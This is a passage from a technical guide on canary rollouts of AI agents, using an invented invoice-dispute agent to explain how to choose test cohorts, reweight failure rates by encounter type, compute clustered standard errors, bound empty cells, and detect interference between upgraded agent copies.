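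Routing doesn't test whether the new version causes disputes. The new version may handle routine invoices badly and annoy suppliers, causing disputes that the old version would have avoided, but routing sends it only disputes that began under the old version. Routing also can't show how a supplier's behaviour changes after several weeks of dealing with the new version. A team that fills its cells this way should still have the new version handle everything for some tenants.

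The developer can also invite outside partners, such as a flour mill that uses another vendor's billing agent. A partner brings a real agent whose instructions and interests the developer would find hard to imitate. But companies that accept are probably better organised than most. In a database of 1,903 microfinance institutions, Allcott found that lenders that had worked with researchers on trials differed from the others on six of eight characteristics. A partner may also watch its agent more closely during a trial and fix problems that it would normally leave for weeks. Inviting partners is a good way to find out whether two systems work together at all, but it will probably make the failure rate look too low.

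The last option is to build the counterparts, either as scripts or as language models that play a role. Scripts are repeatable, so they suit known problems such as a supplier who sends the same invoice twice. But they can't respond to arguments their author didn't expect.

*Melting Pot*, a suite of tests for groups of learning agents, is an early model for this approach. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) separates the focal population, the agents being tested, from a background population that fills the other roles. The focal agents never meet the background agents during training, so the test measures how well they handle unfamiliar agents. The original, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), had about 85 scenarios, and its developers expected to add new background populations as learning systems improved. A canary team can apply the same separation by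 keeping some counterparts out of the agent's development. It can't copy the proportions of each kind of counterpart, because the designers of a background population choose who is in it.

Simulated people are a weaker substitute for real people than simulated agents are for real agents. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks with an airline's or a shop's service agent, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The customer is the agent's counterpart in these tasks. The models were too cooperative. They tended to give all the information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else where people would have objected. On a scale of 0 to 100 for resemblance to people, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7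 against each other. The simulated customers also made the agent look more successful than it was with people.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the same shop agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also compared simulated customers with real people in the United States on 18 tasks. People succeeded only 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had succeeded 60% of the time, but 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had failed in all five runs. Because the errors went in both directions, a team can't correct for them by subtracting a few points from the success rate.

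Some of that second gap may be due to chance. A task with a true success rate of 30% will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, and Seshadri and colleagues used those same five runs to decide which tasks were hardest. Chance is a weaker explanation for the overestimate on the easier tasks, although there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers were also a much poorer guide to the second group.

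Simulated counterparts are therefore better for finding faults than for estimating how often they happen. The team should record which encounters used simulated counterparts and exclude them from its coverage calculation. If it has to rely on simulated encounters for a cell, it should give at least some of the same cases to real people and compare the results.

### Risky cells

A team may object that it left some cells out on purpose. An untested agent could do the most damage in disputes with unknown suppliers, so choosing tenants who have many of these disputes seems careless.

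This is a good reason to start elsewhere, but leaving a cell out of the canary only postpones the risk. If the new version fails in 10% of disputes with other vendors' agents, full deployment will produce 1,000 failures a month from the fleet's 10,000 disputes. A canary with 300 such disputes would produce about 30 failures, and the team would have a 90% chance of seeing at least one in the first 22 disputes.

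Surgery shows what can happen when a trial leaves out the harder cases. Allcott describes two large 1990s trials of an operation for hardened arteries in the neck. Only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates could take part. After the trials found that the operation worked fairly well, its use nearly doubled. Later research found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been better for some patients.

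If a cell is too dangerous to test, the team can narrow its claim. Tipton points out that if only large schools can join a trial, its results apply to small ones only if the programme's effect doesn't depend on size. A developer can likewise release the new version only for the cells it tested and keep the old version, or a person, for the others. This is the right choice if a single failure could be disastrous. For ordinary disputes, the team can test the cell with limits on the harm. The figures in the following comparison are invented, and the conclusions come from reasoning rather than from trials of agents.

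Staged permissions limit the cost of each mistake. The team might let the new version settle disputes of up to €50 on its own, then €500, then any amount. If it settles 30 of 300 disputes badly at the first stage, the loss is at most €1,500. But small disputes may be easier than large ones, and a supplier has less reason to mislead an agent over €50. The team should treat each stage as a separate cell and not assume that success at €50 will continue at €5,000.

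The agent can work on disputes of any size if a clerk approves each settlement before it goes out. Suppose the agent drafts 30 bad settlements in 300 disputes and the clerk catches 24. Only six reach a supplier, so a team that counts only sent settlements will report a failure rate of 2%. To count all 30, the team has to save the agent's drafts. Even then, the clerk's corrections change the rest of the conversation, so the team doesn't learn how the supplier would have responded to the agent's mistake. Clerks may also become less careful after approving a hundred good drafts.

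With reversible tasks, nobody has to interrupt the agent's conversation. The bakery and the supplier could agree, for example, that either side may reopen a settlement within 14 days. This comes closest to normal use, but it protects only against mistakes that somebody notices in time and can undo. It won't help if the agent sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger. A supplier who knows it can reopen the settlement may also bargain less carefully.

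A team can reasonably start by requiring human approval, which shows what the agent would do before anyone is hurt. If the drafts are good, the team can allow reversible settlements with a low limit on the amount, and then raise the limit. Each step removes a protection that could have hidden a failure.

### Consent

Tenants chosen for their difficult encounters take on more of the risk than other customers do. The developer should tell them why it chose them, let them leave at any time, and pay for losses that the new version causes. Many will still refuse, and the team can then move down Tipton's ranked list. Unlike most education researchers, the team can still observe those who refuse, because they keep using the old version. If the old version fails more often for them than for the tenants who agreed, even within the same cell, the canary will probably underestimate how often the new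 version fails.

Opower avoided most refusals by enrolling households automatically. The households generally didn't know they were in a study, and they had to call their electricity company to stop the letters. In the average programme, about 0.6% did so in the first year. Automatic enrolment may be acceptable for a letter with energy-saving tips, but an agent that can give away a customer's money needs the customer's explicit agreement. Automatic enrolment also wouldn't remove all of the selection, since Opower's early results were too high even with it.

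The suppliers haven't agreed to take part in the trial, and their money is at stake too. Asking each one for consent before every dispute would be impractical, and those who agreed would probably be the easiest to deal with. Telling a supplier that it is dealing with a trial version could also change how it or its agent behaves. The developer could instead notify all the tenants' suppliers that some messages over the next three months may come from a trial version, without saying which ones. It should send the same notice to the control tenants' suppliers, so that the notice doesn't affect the comparison. It should also give every supplier the name of a person who can correct mistakes, and let those who object deal with that person from the start.

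## Reweighting canary results by encounter

Some tenants refuse to join a canary and some suppliers ask for a human, so even a well-chosen cohort rarely matches the target mix exactly. The team can correct part of the mismatch afterwards by reweighting, or counting some encounters more and others less until their shares match the target. Pollsters do the same when too few young people answer a survey. The methods below come from surveys, medical trials and social science, and the invoice figures are invented.

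### Deriving the weights

Suppose the new version fails at the same rate within each cell in the canary and in full deployment. The deployment's failure rate is then the sum of $t_c r_c$ over all cells, where $t_c$ is the target share. The team can estimate $r_c$ by dividing the cell's failures $f_c$ by its encounters $n_c$. Since $n_c$ is the canary share $s_c$ times the total number of encounters $n$,

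$$\hat R = \sum_c t_c\,\frac{f_c}{n_c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c \frac{t_c}{s_c}\, f_c$$

Each encounter in cell $c$ therefore gets the weight $w_c = t_c / s_c$. Statisticians call this post-stratification because they sort the sample into strata after collecting it. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), which describes Meta's software for correcting biased samples, lists post-stratification among the most common ways to weight a survey.

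Here is the calculation for the invoice agent, with its earlier shares and failure rates and 10,000 canary encounters.

| Cell | Encounters | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-vendor agent, routine | 5,000 | 50 | 0.3 | 15 |
| Same-vendor agent, disputed | 1,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Other-vendor agent, routine | 1,000 | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Other-vendor agent, disputed | 200 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
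| Human, routine | 2,500 | 25 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Human, disputed | 300 | 12 | 3.33 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 147 | | 345 |

The observed failure rate is 1.47% and the weighted rate is 3.45%. Most of the increase comes from disputes with other vendors' agents. The canary had 200 of these disputes, but 10,000 encounters in full deployment would include 2,000, so each one gets a weight of 10.

### Why weighting by user can fail

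A team that already has customer records may prefer to weight by user. Suppose small firms account for 80% of encounters in the canary but only 40% in full deployment, and large firms account for the rest. Weighting each small-firm encounter by 0.5 and each large-firm encounter by 3 makes the two groups' shares match those in full deployment.

If small and large firms in the canary have the same encounter shares, and failure rates depend only on the cell, both groups fail 1.47% of the time. The weighted rate is

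$$0.4 \times 1.47\% + 0.6 \times 1.47\% = 1.47\%$$

Disputes with other vendors' agents still make up 2% of encounters after weighting, and the weights have made the estimate less precise, by about as much as discarding half the data would. A team that uses user weights should recalculate each cell's share after applying them to check that it is close to the target.

User weights help when different kinds of user have different encounters. If the canary includes both bakeries and hospital kitchens, weighting the hospital kitchens correctly will increase the share of encounters with other vendors' agents. This corrects the mix completely only if the hospital kitchens in the canary have the same encounter shares as those outside it.

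Researchers have weighted pairs rather than people in at least one comparable setting. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) studied whether a computer science conference would get better reviews if it assigned papers differently. The conference had 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers, and its assignment algorithm included some randomness to make collusion harder. The researchers weighted each reviewer-paper pair by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Judging by reviewers' reported expertise and confidence, they found that the conference should give more weight to the similarity between a paper and the reviewer's own work.

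Weighting only the reviewers would have missed this, since the same reviewer can be an expert on one paper and a poor choice for another. Saveski and colleagues could calculate the probabilities because the algorithm set them, but a canary team usually has to estimate its shares from logs.

### The cost in precision

Large weights make an estimate depend on a few encounters. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would give about the same precision:

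$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{n}{1 + CV^2}$$

Here $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. *weightflow* (2026), which describes a package for weighting surveys, gives both forms. If all weights are equal, $CV$ is zero and weighting doesn't reduce the effective sample size. The invoice canary's 10,000 encounters have an effective sample size of about 2,890.

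Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, as Sarig and colleagues point out. Here they are clearly related, since the encounters with the largest weight also fail most often. The team can calculate the standard error directly from the cells instead:

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_c t_c^2\, \frac{r_c(1-r_c)}{n_c}}$$

This gives a standard error of 0.46 percentage points, compared with 0.12 for the unweighted rate. About 85% of the variance comes from the 200 disputes with other vendors' agents. A random sample of about 1,560 encounters from the target mix would have the same standard error, so Kish's figure of 2,890 is too high.

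The 95% interval for the weighted rate is about 2.5% to 4.4%. The unweighted interval is much narrower, 1.2% to 1.7%, but it excludes the true rate of 3.45%. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) accounts for such bias by converting a sample's size to the size of a random sample with the same average squared error. By this measure, the 10,000 unweighted encounters are equivalent to about 85 random ones. A real team couldn't calculate this figure until it knew the true rate, but it is a good reason not to trust a canary just because it is large.

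If the team needs a more precise estimate, it should add disputes with other vendors' agents. Another 200 of these would reduce the standard error from 0.46 to 0.35 points, whereas another 5,000 routine invoices with same-vendor agents would hardly change it.

Reweighting also makes the comparison between versions less precise. *Worth Weighting?* (2017), a paper on survey experiments, recommends estimating the treatment effect within each stratum and then averaging the estimates, weighted by stratum size, partly because this method relies on very weak assumptions about the data. A canary team can do the same by subtracting the old version's failure rate from the new one's in each cell and averaging the differences, weighted by the target shares.

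Suppose the control tenants also had 10,000 encounters in the canary's mix. The old version failed in 2% of routine invoices, whatever the counterpart. In disputes, it failed 3% of the time with same-vendor agents, 5% with other vendors' agents and 4% with people. Without weights, the old version fails 2.22% of the time, so the new one looks better by 0.75 points, with an interval from about 0.4 to 1.1. With weights, the old version fails 2.85% of the time and the new one is worse by 0.60 points. But the interval runs from 0.5 points better to 1.7 points worse, so the weighted results don't show which version is better.

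The target shares are uncertain too. If they come from a random sample of 2,000 encounters in current traffic, sampling error in the shares adds almost nothing to the standard error. A forecast for a new launch can be much further off. If disputes with other vendors' agents turn out to be 15% of encounters instead of 20%, and routine invoices from the same agents make up the difference, the weighted rate falls from 3.45% to 3.05%.

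### Repeated encounters between the same parties

These standard errors assume that every encounter is independent, but the same bakery may argue with the same mill every week. If the mill's agent writes delivery dates in a format that the new version misreads, the new version will fail in many of their disputes for the same reason. Twenty failures with one mill are much weaker evidence about other suppliers than twenty failures with twenty different mills.

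Clustered standard errors allow for this. The analyst puts encounters that may go wrong together into a cluster and adds up their errors before squaring them. For the weighted canary, the formula is

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_g \Big(\sum_{i \in g} w_i\,(y_i - \hat r_{c(i)})\Big)^2$$

where $g$ is a cluster, $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and $\hat r_{c(i)}$ is the failure rate in that encounter's cell. If failures within a cluster are unrelated, positive and negative errors mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they tend to happen together, the errors add up and the result is larger.

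Clustering can make a big difference to standard errors in tests of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three sets of questions. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage, 1.88 times on a mathematics test that repeated each question in several languages, and only 1.10 times on another reading test.

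Suppose the invoice agent's 200 disputes with other vendors' agents involve eight suppliers, with 25 disputes each, and the correlation is 0.1, as in the earlier example of six suppliers. The variance in this cell is then 3.4 times as large. Even if encounters in the other cells are independent, the overall standard error rises from 0.46 to 0.80 percentage points, and the interval widens to 1.9–5.0%.

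Clustering by pair, such as one bakery and one mill, isn't enough, because a clerk's odd instructions can spoil a bakery's encounters with all its suppliers, and a mill's faulty software can spoil its encounters with all its customers. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, found the same problem in a study of military disputes that had 39,988 observations from only 146 countries. The standard error for the effect of an alliance was 0.069 without clustering, 0.175 with clustering by pair, and 0.265 when they also allowed for each country's appearance in many pairs.

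If tenants and suppliers are separate groups, the team can calculate the variance three times, clustering by tenant, by supplier and by tenant-supplier pair. It then adds the first two results and subtracts the third, because both of them include it. If the same company can be both a tenant and a supplier, the team needs the method that Aronow and colleagues used for pairs of countries.

In their simulations, that method became reliable with about 50 to 100 units. Eight suppliers are far too few, so the team should also report the results for each supplier and recalculate the overall rate leaving out one supplier at a time. If ten of the 20 failures involved a single mill, leaving it out would reduce the weighted rate from 3.45% to 2.6%.

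Error bars for small cells need care even when encounters are independent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. With two failures in 20 disputes, that approximation gives a 95% interval from −3% to 23%, although a failure rate can't be negative. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 3% to 30%. With 20 failures in 200 independent disputes, the two methods almost agree.

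### Whether the canary's rates carry over

Encounter weights correct the shares of the cells, but not differences in the failure rates within them. Researchers who apply a trial's results to a wider population have worked out what has to be true for such a correction to work. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, give two main conditions, which carry over to a canary as follows:

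- Every cell in the target mix has some chance of appearing in the canary (positivity).
- Within a cell, encounters in the canary fail at the same rate as those in the deployment (exchangeability).

They also require that there is no interference, which weights can't remove.

The team can check positivity by counting encounters. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) notes that this condition is testable in principle, but a team can only look for gaps in the cells it has defined. Exchangeability is harder to check because nobody has yet seen the new version's failure rates in full deployment. According to *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018), researchers have to judge both conditions from their knowledge of the subject.

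The *Literary Digest* poll before the US presidential election of 1936 is an example of a failure of exchangeability. The magazine received about 2.4 million replies and predicted a clear win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won 62% of the vote. The magazine had found voters through its own readers, phone lists and club memberships, which left out many poorer people. Sarig and colleagues cite research that attributes the error mainly to the low response rate of 24%, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to reply. Weighting by income would have helped correct for the missing poorer voters but probably not for the low response rate, since the people who replied could differ from their neighbours with the same income.

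A canary team can look for the same problem by comparing cohorts inside one cell. Suppose the team ran a staff trial before the opt-in canary, and each had 200 disputes with other vendors' agents. The new version failed in 4% of the staff's disputes and 10% of the opt-in tenants' disputes. The difference is 6 points, with an interval from about 1 to 11 points if the disputes are independent, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

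The failure rate in this cell therefore depends on something the cell doesn't record. Perhaps the staff's disputes were with large suppliers, or the staff corrected the agent before its mistakes reached anyone. The team should look for the cause and split the cell if it finds one. The 7% average doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on how many disputes each cohort happened to have. The overall failure rate is 2.25% with the staff's figure and 3.45% with the opt-in tenants'. Ordinary customers may have a higher failure rate than either group. If the new version fails in 15% of their disputes, the overall rate is 4.45%.

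As a second test, the team can compare the old version's failure rates for the control tenants and the rest of the fleet. Degtiar and Rose describe this kind of comparison between people in a trial and similar people outside it who receive the same treatment. If the old version fails in 5% of other-vendor disputes for the control tenants but 8% for everyone else, the tenants chosen for the canary have easier disputes within the same cell. If the new version's failure rate rises in the same proportion, it will be 16% in this cell rather than 10%, and 4.65% overall.

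Passing either test supports exchangeability but doesn't prove it. Staff and volunteers may both have easier suppliers than ordinary customers. The new version may also perform worse because of something that never affected the old one, such as a rude email. Both comparisons need an equivalence test, as the crossed test did.

The team may want to define its cells in more detail to make exchangeability more plausible. Adding details that don't affect failures will make the weights more variable and the estimate less precise, but Degtiar and Rose write that leaving out details that change the results is usually the greater concern.

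### Cells with no encounters

Weights can't correct for a cell that has no encounters. Suppose the invoice canary had no disputes with other vendors' agents. The other five cells contribute 1.45 points to the overall failure rate. The missing cell is 20% of the target, and the new version could fail in none of those disputes or in all of them. The data are therefore compatible with any overall rate from 1.45% to 21.45%.

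Ordinary software may not warn the team about the empty cell. A program that drops it and rescales the others will report a failure rate of 1.8%. The effective sample size will rise from 2,890 to about 4,370 because the encounters with the largest weight are gone. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026), which measures how well surveys match populations, notes that the usual formulas for the design effect and effective sample size assume at least one respondent in every stratum, so it uses versions adjusted for coverage.

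Worst-case ranges like this are often too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried them in 1953 for surveys with missing answers and gave them up because they were so conservative. The economist Charles Manski later revived the idea. *The Role of Distributional Overlap on the Precision Gain of Bounds* (2021) explains that he recommended starting with what the data alone can establish, so that researchers who disagree about assumptions at least begin from the same place. A team can then add assumptions one at a time and see how much each narrows the range.

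Saveski and colleagues used two kinds of assumption for pairs of reviewer and paper that could not have occurred under the old policy. One was that a pair with a better match on every measure would produce a review at least as good, and the other was that similar pairs would produce similar reviews. For the invoice agent, routine invoices with other vendors' agents fail 2% of the time, and the team might assume that disputes with those agents fail at least as often. This would raise the lower end of the range from 1.45% to 1.85% but would not change the upper end, which matters more for safety.

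Such assumptions can also be wrong. *An Evaluation of Bounding Approaches for Generalization* (2018) tested one about which way a study's participants differ from everyone else. The assumption made the worst-case range 40% narrower on average. The narrower range contained the true answer nearly every time when the assumption was plausible, but less than half the time when it was only weakly plausible.

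Outside evidence can lower the upper end of the range. In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) used a trial that sent people text messages offering either home test kits for sexually transmitted infections or testing at a clinic. They removed all the women from the data, then tried to predict the kits' effect at a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. They could check their predictions against the women's real results.

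Zivich and colleagues first tried two common shortcuts: studying only men and ignoring gender. Both overestimated the benefit because the kits increased testing more among men. They then added a separate model of how women would respond. With accurate outside information, they came very close to the answer from the full data, though with less precision. With deliberately inaccurate information, they overestimated the benefit again.

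The invoice agent's true failure rate in the example is 3.45%, and both shortcuts underestimate it. A team that leaves out the missing disputes gets 1.8%, which is a fair figure for only 80% of the deployment. A team that ignores the type of counterpart might use the other disputes' average failure rate, 2.5%, for the missing ones and get an overall rate of 1.9%.

The crossed test is a better source. Suppose the new version failed in 12% of 300 test disputes with a panel of other vendors' agents. The interval for that rate is roughly 8% to 16%, which gives an overall rate of 3.1% to 4.6%. This assumes that real suppliers' agents are like those in the panel. Results from the old version in the same cell can also help if the team has reason to think the two versions fail in similar ways.

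Real disputes are even better, and a small number of them can narrow the range considerably. If the team routes 30 to the new version and three fail, an exact 95% interval for the cell's failure rate runs from 2% to 27%. The range for the overall failure rate is then 1.9% to 6.8%, about 5 percentage points wide instead of 20.

Unfinished encounters need similar treatment. In the conference data, Saveski and colleagues assumed that reviewers who submitted nothing were just busy, and filled in the average for their missing reviews. For reviewers who submitted only some reviews, they used worst-case values for the rest, since those reviewers may have skipped papers that matched them poorly. In a canary, disputes still open at the end are probably the difficult ones. If 20 of the 200 other-vendor disputes have failed and ten are open, the failure rate in that cell is between 10% and 15%, and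 the overall rate is between 3.45% and 4.45%.

### Raking

A team may know what share of its future encounters will be with each type of counterpart and what share will be disputes, but not what share will be disputes with each type. Raking uses the two sets of totals to reweight the canary results. In the invoice target, 20% of encounters are with same-vendor agents, 50% with other vendors' agents and 30% with people, and 35% of all encounters are disputes. In the canary, the shares are 60%, 12% and 28%, and 15% of all encounters are disputes.

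The team first weights the canary to match the counterpart totals, which brings the share of disputes to only 14.9%. It then multiplies the weights of all disputes by about 2.35 and those of routine invoices by about 0.76, which makes the task totals match but leaves the counterpart totals slightly off again. The team repeats the two steps until both sets of totals match closely.

Raking gives the invoice agent a failure rate of 3.36%, close to the correct 3.45%. This works because raking keeps the canary's relationship between counterparts and tasks, and in this example the relationship is similar in the target. But a very different mix could have the same totals. Disputes with other vendors' agents could make up between 0% and 35% of encounters, so at the canary's failure rates, the overall rate could be between 2.15% and 4.30%. Sarig and colleagues also advise against using raking weights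 to study one subgroup, because the weights don't guarantee the right mix within it.

Raking can hide an empty cell. If the canary had no disputes with other vendors' agents, that cell would stay at zero whatever its weight. Raking would reach the total number of disputes by giving more weight to disputes with the other two types of counterpart. Both sets of totals would match exactly, and the estimated failure rate would be 2.2%.

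### Outcome models

An outcome model predicts the failure rate from the features of an encounter. The team fits it to the canary's data, predicts the rate in every cell and averages the predictions, weighted by target share. The main advantage is that the model can use data from similar cells to improve its estimates for small ones. Suppose a cell has six failures in 30 disputes, or 20%, while the failure rate in similar cells is 8%. If the model weights the 8% rate as if it came from 60 encounters, its estimate for the cell is (6 + 0.08 × 60) / 90 = 12%. Pollsters often combine this kind of pooling with post-stratification.

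Estimating a missing cell from the others assumes that the cells are similar or that the model has the right form. In the canary, routine invoices fail 1% of the time with same-vendor agents and 2% with other vendors' agents, and disputes with same-vendor agents fail 2% of the time. If disputes with other vendors' agents are missing, one model might add one percentage point for the other vendor and predict 3%, while another might double the rate and predict 4%. Both models are reasonable, but their predictions are far below the true rate of 10%, and the canary has no data that could reveal the error.

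### Weight trimming

Trimming caps large weights so that a few encounters can't dominate the result. If the invoice team caps weights at 3 and rescales them, the standard error falls from 0.46 to 0.25 percentage points. But the estimated failure rate also falls, to 2.4%, because disputes with other vendors' agents now count as only 7% of encounters. The new interval, about 1.9% to 2.9%, is narrower but does not contain the true rate.

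Degtiar and Rose warn that trimming changes the population the result applies to. Trimming does little harm if the encounters with large weights fail about as often as the rest. But in a canary, these encounters come from the cells the cohort avoided, which may well be the hardest ones. A team that trims should report the result with and without trimming.

### When to report a range

The team shouldn't report a single corrected failure rate if a plausible change in its assumptions would change its decision. This is likely when an important cell is empty or nearly so, when two cohorts' failure rates differ within a cell for unknown reasons, or when one supplier accounts for much of the result. It can also happen when the target is a set of scenarios. In these cases, the team should report the failure rate and number of encounters for each cell, along with the range of overall rates.

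The rates by cell are useful in any case, because another team may have a different mix. Comparisons between models also depend on the mix. *OmniStepBench* (2026) tested 42 models on 233 tasks and found that their ranking varied with the type of work. It describes its overall scores as evidence about one mix of tasks, not a universal ranking.

A wide range can still be enough for a decision. When the canary includes no disputes with other vendors' agents, the lowest possible failure rate in the invoice example is 1.45%. A developer that requires a rate below 1% can therefore reject the new version without data for the missing cell. If the developer accepts rates up to 5%, the team needs more than 30 disputes, because the range after 30 is 1.9% to 6.8%, which still extends past the limit.

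## Widening the rollout when the new model changes who meets whom

Even a canary that matches today's mix in every cell can mislead, because agents running the new version will also become counterparts. Suppose the vendor of the bakery's invoice agent also sells billing agents to suppliers, and puts the same new model into both products. In the canary, a bakery's upgraded agent deals mostly with suppliers' agents that still run the old model, but after full rollout all of those agents run the new one.

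How often two upgraded agents meet depends on the rollout share, which is the fraction of the fleet that has the new version. If the vendor upgrades copies at random, and each copy is equally likely to deal with any other (random mixing), then at a 5% share a new copy meets another new copy in 5% of its fleet encounters. At full rollout it does so in all of them. For a rollout share $p$, the failure rate over all encounters within the fleet is

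$$F(p) = (1-p)^2 f_{OO} + 2p(1-p)\, f_{NO} + p^2 f_{NN}$$

where $f_{OO}$ is the failure rate between two old copies, $f_{NO}$ between a new and an old one, and $f_{NN}$ between two new ones.

In an invented example, the new model tends to wait for the other side to name a figure first when it negotiates an invoice dispute. If the other side is an old copy, it names a figure and the dispute proceeds, but two new copies may wait for each other until the invoice is overdue. The failure rate is 1.94% between two old copies, 2.39% between an old copy and a new one, and 7.28% between two new copies.

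| Rollout share | New copies' failure rate | Old copies' failure rate | Fleet-wide failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.63% | 1.96% | 2.00% |
| 20% | 3.37% | 2.03% | 2.30% |
| 50% | 4.84% | 2.17% | 3.50% |
| 100% | 7.28% | – | 7.28% |

When new copies make up 5% of the fleet, they fail 0.67 percentage points more often than old ones. Full rollout raises the fleet's failure rate by 5.34 points, eight times that difference.

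How much this matters to customers depends on how often the vendor's agents meet each other. These encounters make up a fifth of the invoice agent's target mix. If their failure rate rose from 1.25% to 7.28%, the overall rate would rise from 3.45% to about 4.7%.

A closed staff cohort has the opposite skew. Suppose all staff have the new version and 90% of their agents' fleet encounters are with other staff agents. The staff's failure rate is then 6.8%, so this trial would reveal the fault that a random 5% canary nearly misses. But the trial includes few encounters between new and old copies, which make up half of all fleet encounters when the rollout is half complete.

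Suppose instead that the fault is in mixed encounters, because the new version writes dates in a format that old copies misread. Mixed encounters fail 7.28% of the time, and encounters between two new copies fail 2.39% of the time. The failure rate in the staff trial is a fairly harmless 2.9%. In the wider rollout, the fleet's failure rate climbs to about 4.7% near the halfway point and then falls to 2.39%.

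### Interference between copies

Both faults are examples of interference, in which one participant's result depends on which version the others have. In *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, Hudgens and Halloran (2008) point out that researchers usually assume there is no interference, although this assumption clearly fails for infectious diseases, where one person's vaccination can protect another.

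The assumption would fail in Anthropic's Project Deal too. A canary that gave the stronger model, Opus, to a few buyers would show a saving of $2.45 per item. If everyone then got Opus, the sellers' gain of $2.68 would cancel that saving, and buyers would pay about $0.23 more than before, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) calls such effects diversionary. Its example is a job training programme that creates no jobs, so its trainees take work that would have gone to other people.

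A team can look for interference by checking whether the gap between the two versions changes as the new version's share grows. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a case at LinkedIn, where a new feature improved the information advertisers use to target members. When few members had the feature, they received many more ads than other members. The gap shrank as more members got the feature, because the advertisers' total budget hardly grew.

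Their simplest test matches participants who had the new version at two stages with similar ones who had the old version at both. It calculates the difference within each pair at each stage, then repeatedly swaps the two stages at random to estimate how often chance alone would produce as large a change in that difference between stages. The test assumes that outside events, such as a holiday, affect everyone equally, and that effects don't carry over from one stage to the next. LinkedIn runs it after a feature reaches 25% of users and uses the result to decide which features need a slower, more careful experiment.

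This test could detect the fault in the waiting agents, since the gap between new and old copies grows from 0.67 points at a 5% share to 2.67 at 50%. But it can miss interference that affects both versions equally. In Project Deal's regression, an Opus buyer saves the same amount however many sellers have Opus, so the gap stays the same even though all buyers pay more as Opus spreads among the sellers. Another of Han and colleagues' tests can use the share of each participant's counterparts that have the new version, which gives it a better chance of finding such an effect if that share varies enough between participants.

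Interference can affect real launch decisions. In *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments*, Tan, Shirani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two experiments on a service they can't name. About 7,000 participants received the change in one experiment and about 4,000 in the other. In the larger experiment, an analysis that ignored interference found no significant effect on the measure used to decide whether to launch. Two methods that allowed for interference both found a significant deterioration. One used records of who dealt with whom, and the other used only how results changed over time. In the smaller experiment, none of the three methods found a significant effect on that measure.

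Nobody knows the true effects in either experiment, so the agreement between the two methods does not prove them right. Some of the researchers also helped develop the methods. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat an ordinary comparison of versions as conclusive.

### Random users, whole clusters and two-stage designs

A vendor can change which versions of an agent meet by changing which customers it upgrades together. Vendors usually upgrade users at random, so new copies deal mostly with old ones. A vendor can instead upgrade whole clusters of customers that deal mainly with each other, such as the bakeries, mills and dairies of one valley, and leave other clusters on the old version.

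If 80% of fleet encounters stay within a cluster, 80% of an upgraded copy's fleet encounters are with new copies. In the waiting-agents example, upgraded copies then fail 6.3% of the time, which is much closer to the 7.28% failure rate at full rollout than to the 2.63% rate in a random 5% canary.

This makes the estimates less precise, because customers in the same valley have a lot in common. Suppose the team has 10,000 encounters, 400 from each of 25 clusters, and the correlation between results within a cluster is only 0.02. By the formula used earlier for repeated disputes with the same suppliers, the 10,000 encounters are equivalent to about 1,100 independent ones.

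Effects can also spread beyond a cluster, as they did when the model in OpenAI's staff cohort posted a method on a public page. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) studies this kind of spread between counties, using community health centres that opened at different times. To estimate the total effect on deaths, it compares counties that had centres with counties that had none and were more than 75 miles from any. It estimates that the centres reduced mortality overall, and the part of the effect due to other counties' centres was distinguishable from zero at every point in time it examined. A vendor that upgrades one region and uses its neighbour as the control could make the kind of mistake this distance rule is meant to prevent, because the upgrade may affect the neighbour too.

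In a two-stage design, the team randomly assigns clusters different rollout shares, then randomly chooses which members of each cluster get the new version. Baird and colleagues credit Hudgens and Halloran with showing that this can separate the effect of having the new version from the effect of being near others who have it. The proof assumes no spillover between clusters.

Suppose the vendor leaves ten clusters on the old version, upgrades 20% of copies in another ten, and upgrades 80% in the last ten. If the clusters don't leak, the failure rates in the example are as follows.

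| Share in the cluster | New copies | Old copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.94% |
| 20% | 3.37% | 2.03% |
| 80% | 6.30% | 2.30% |

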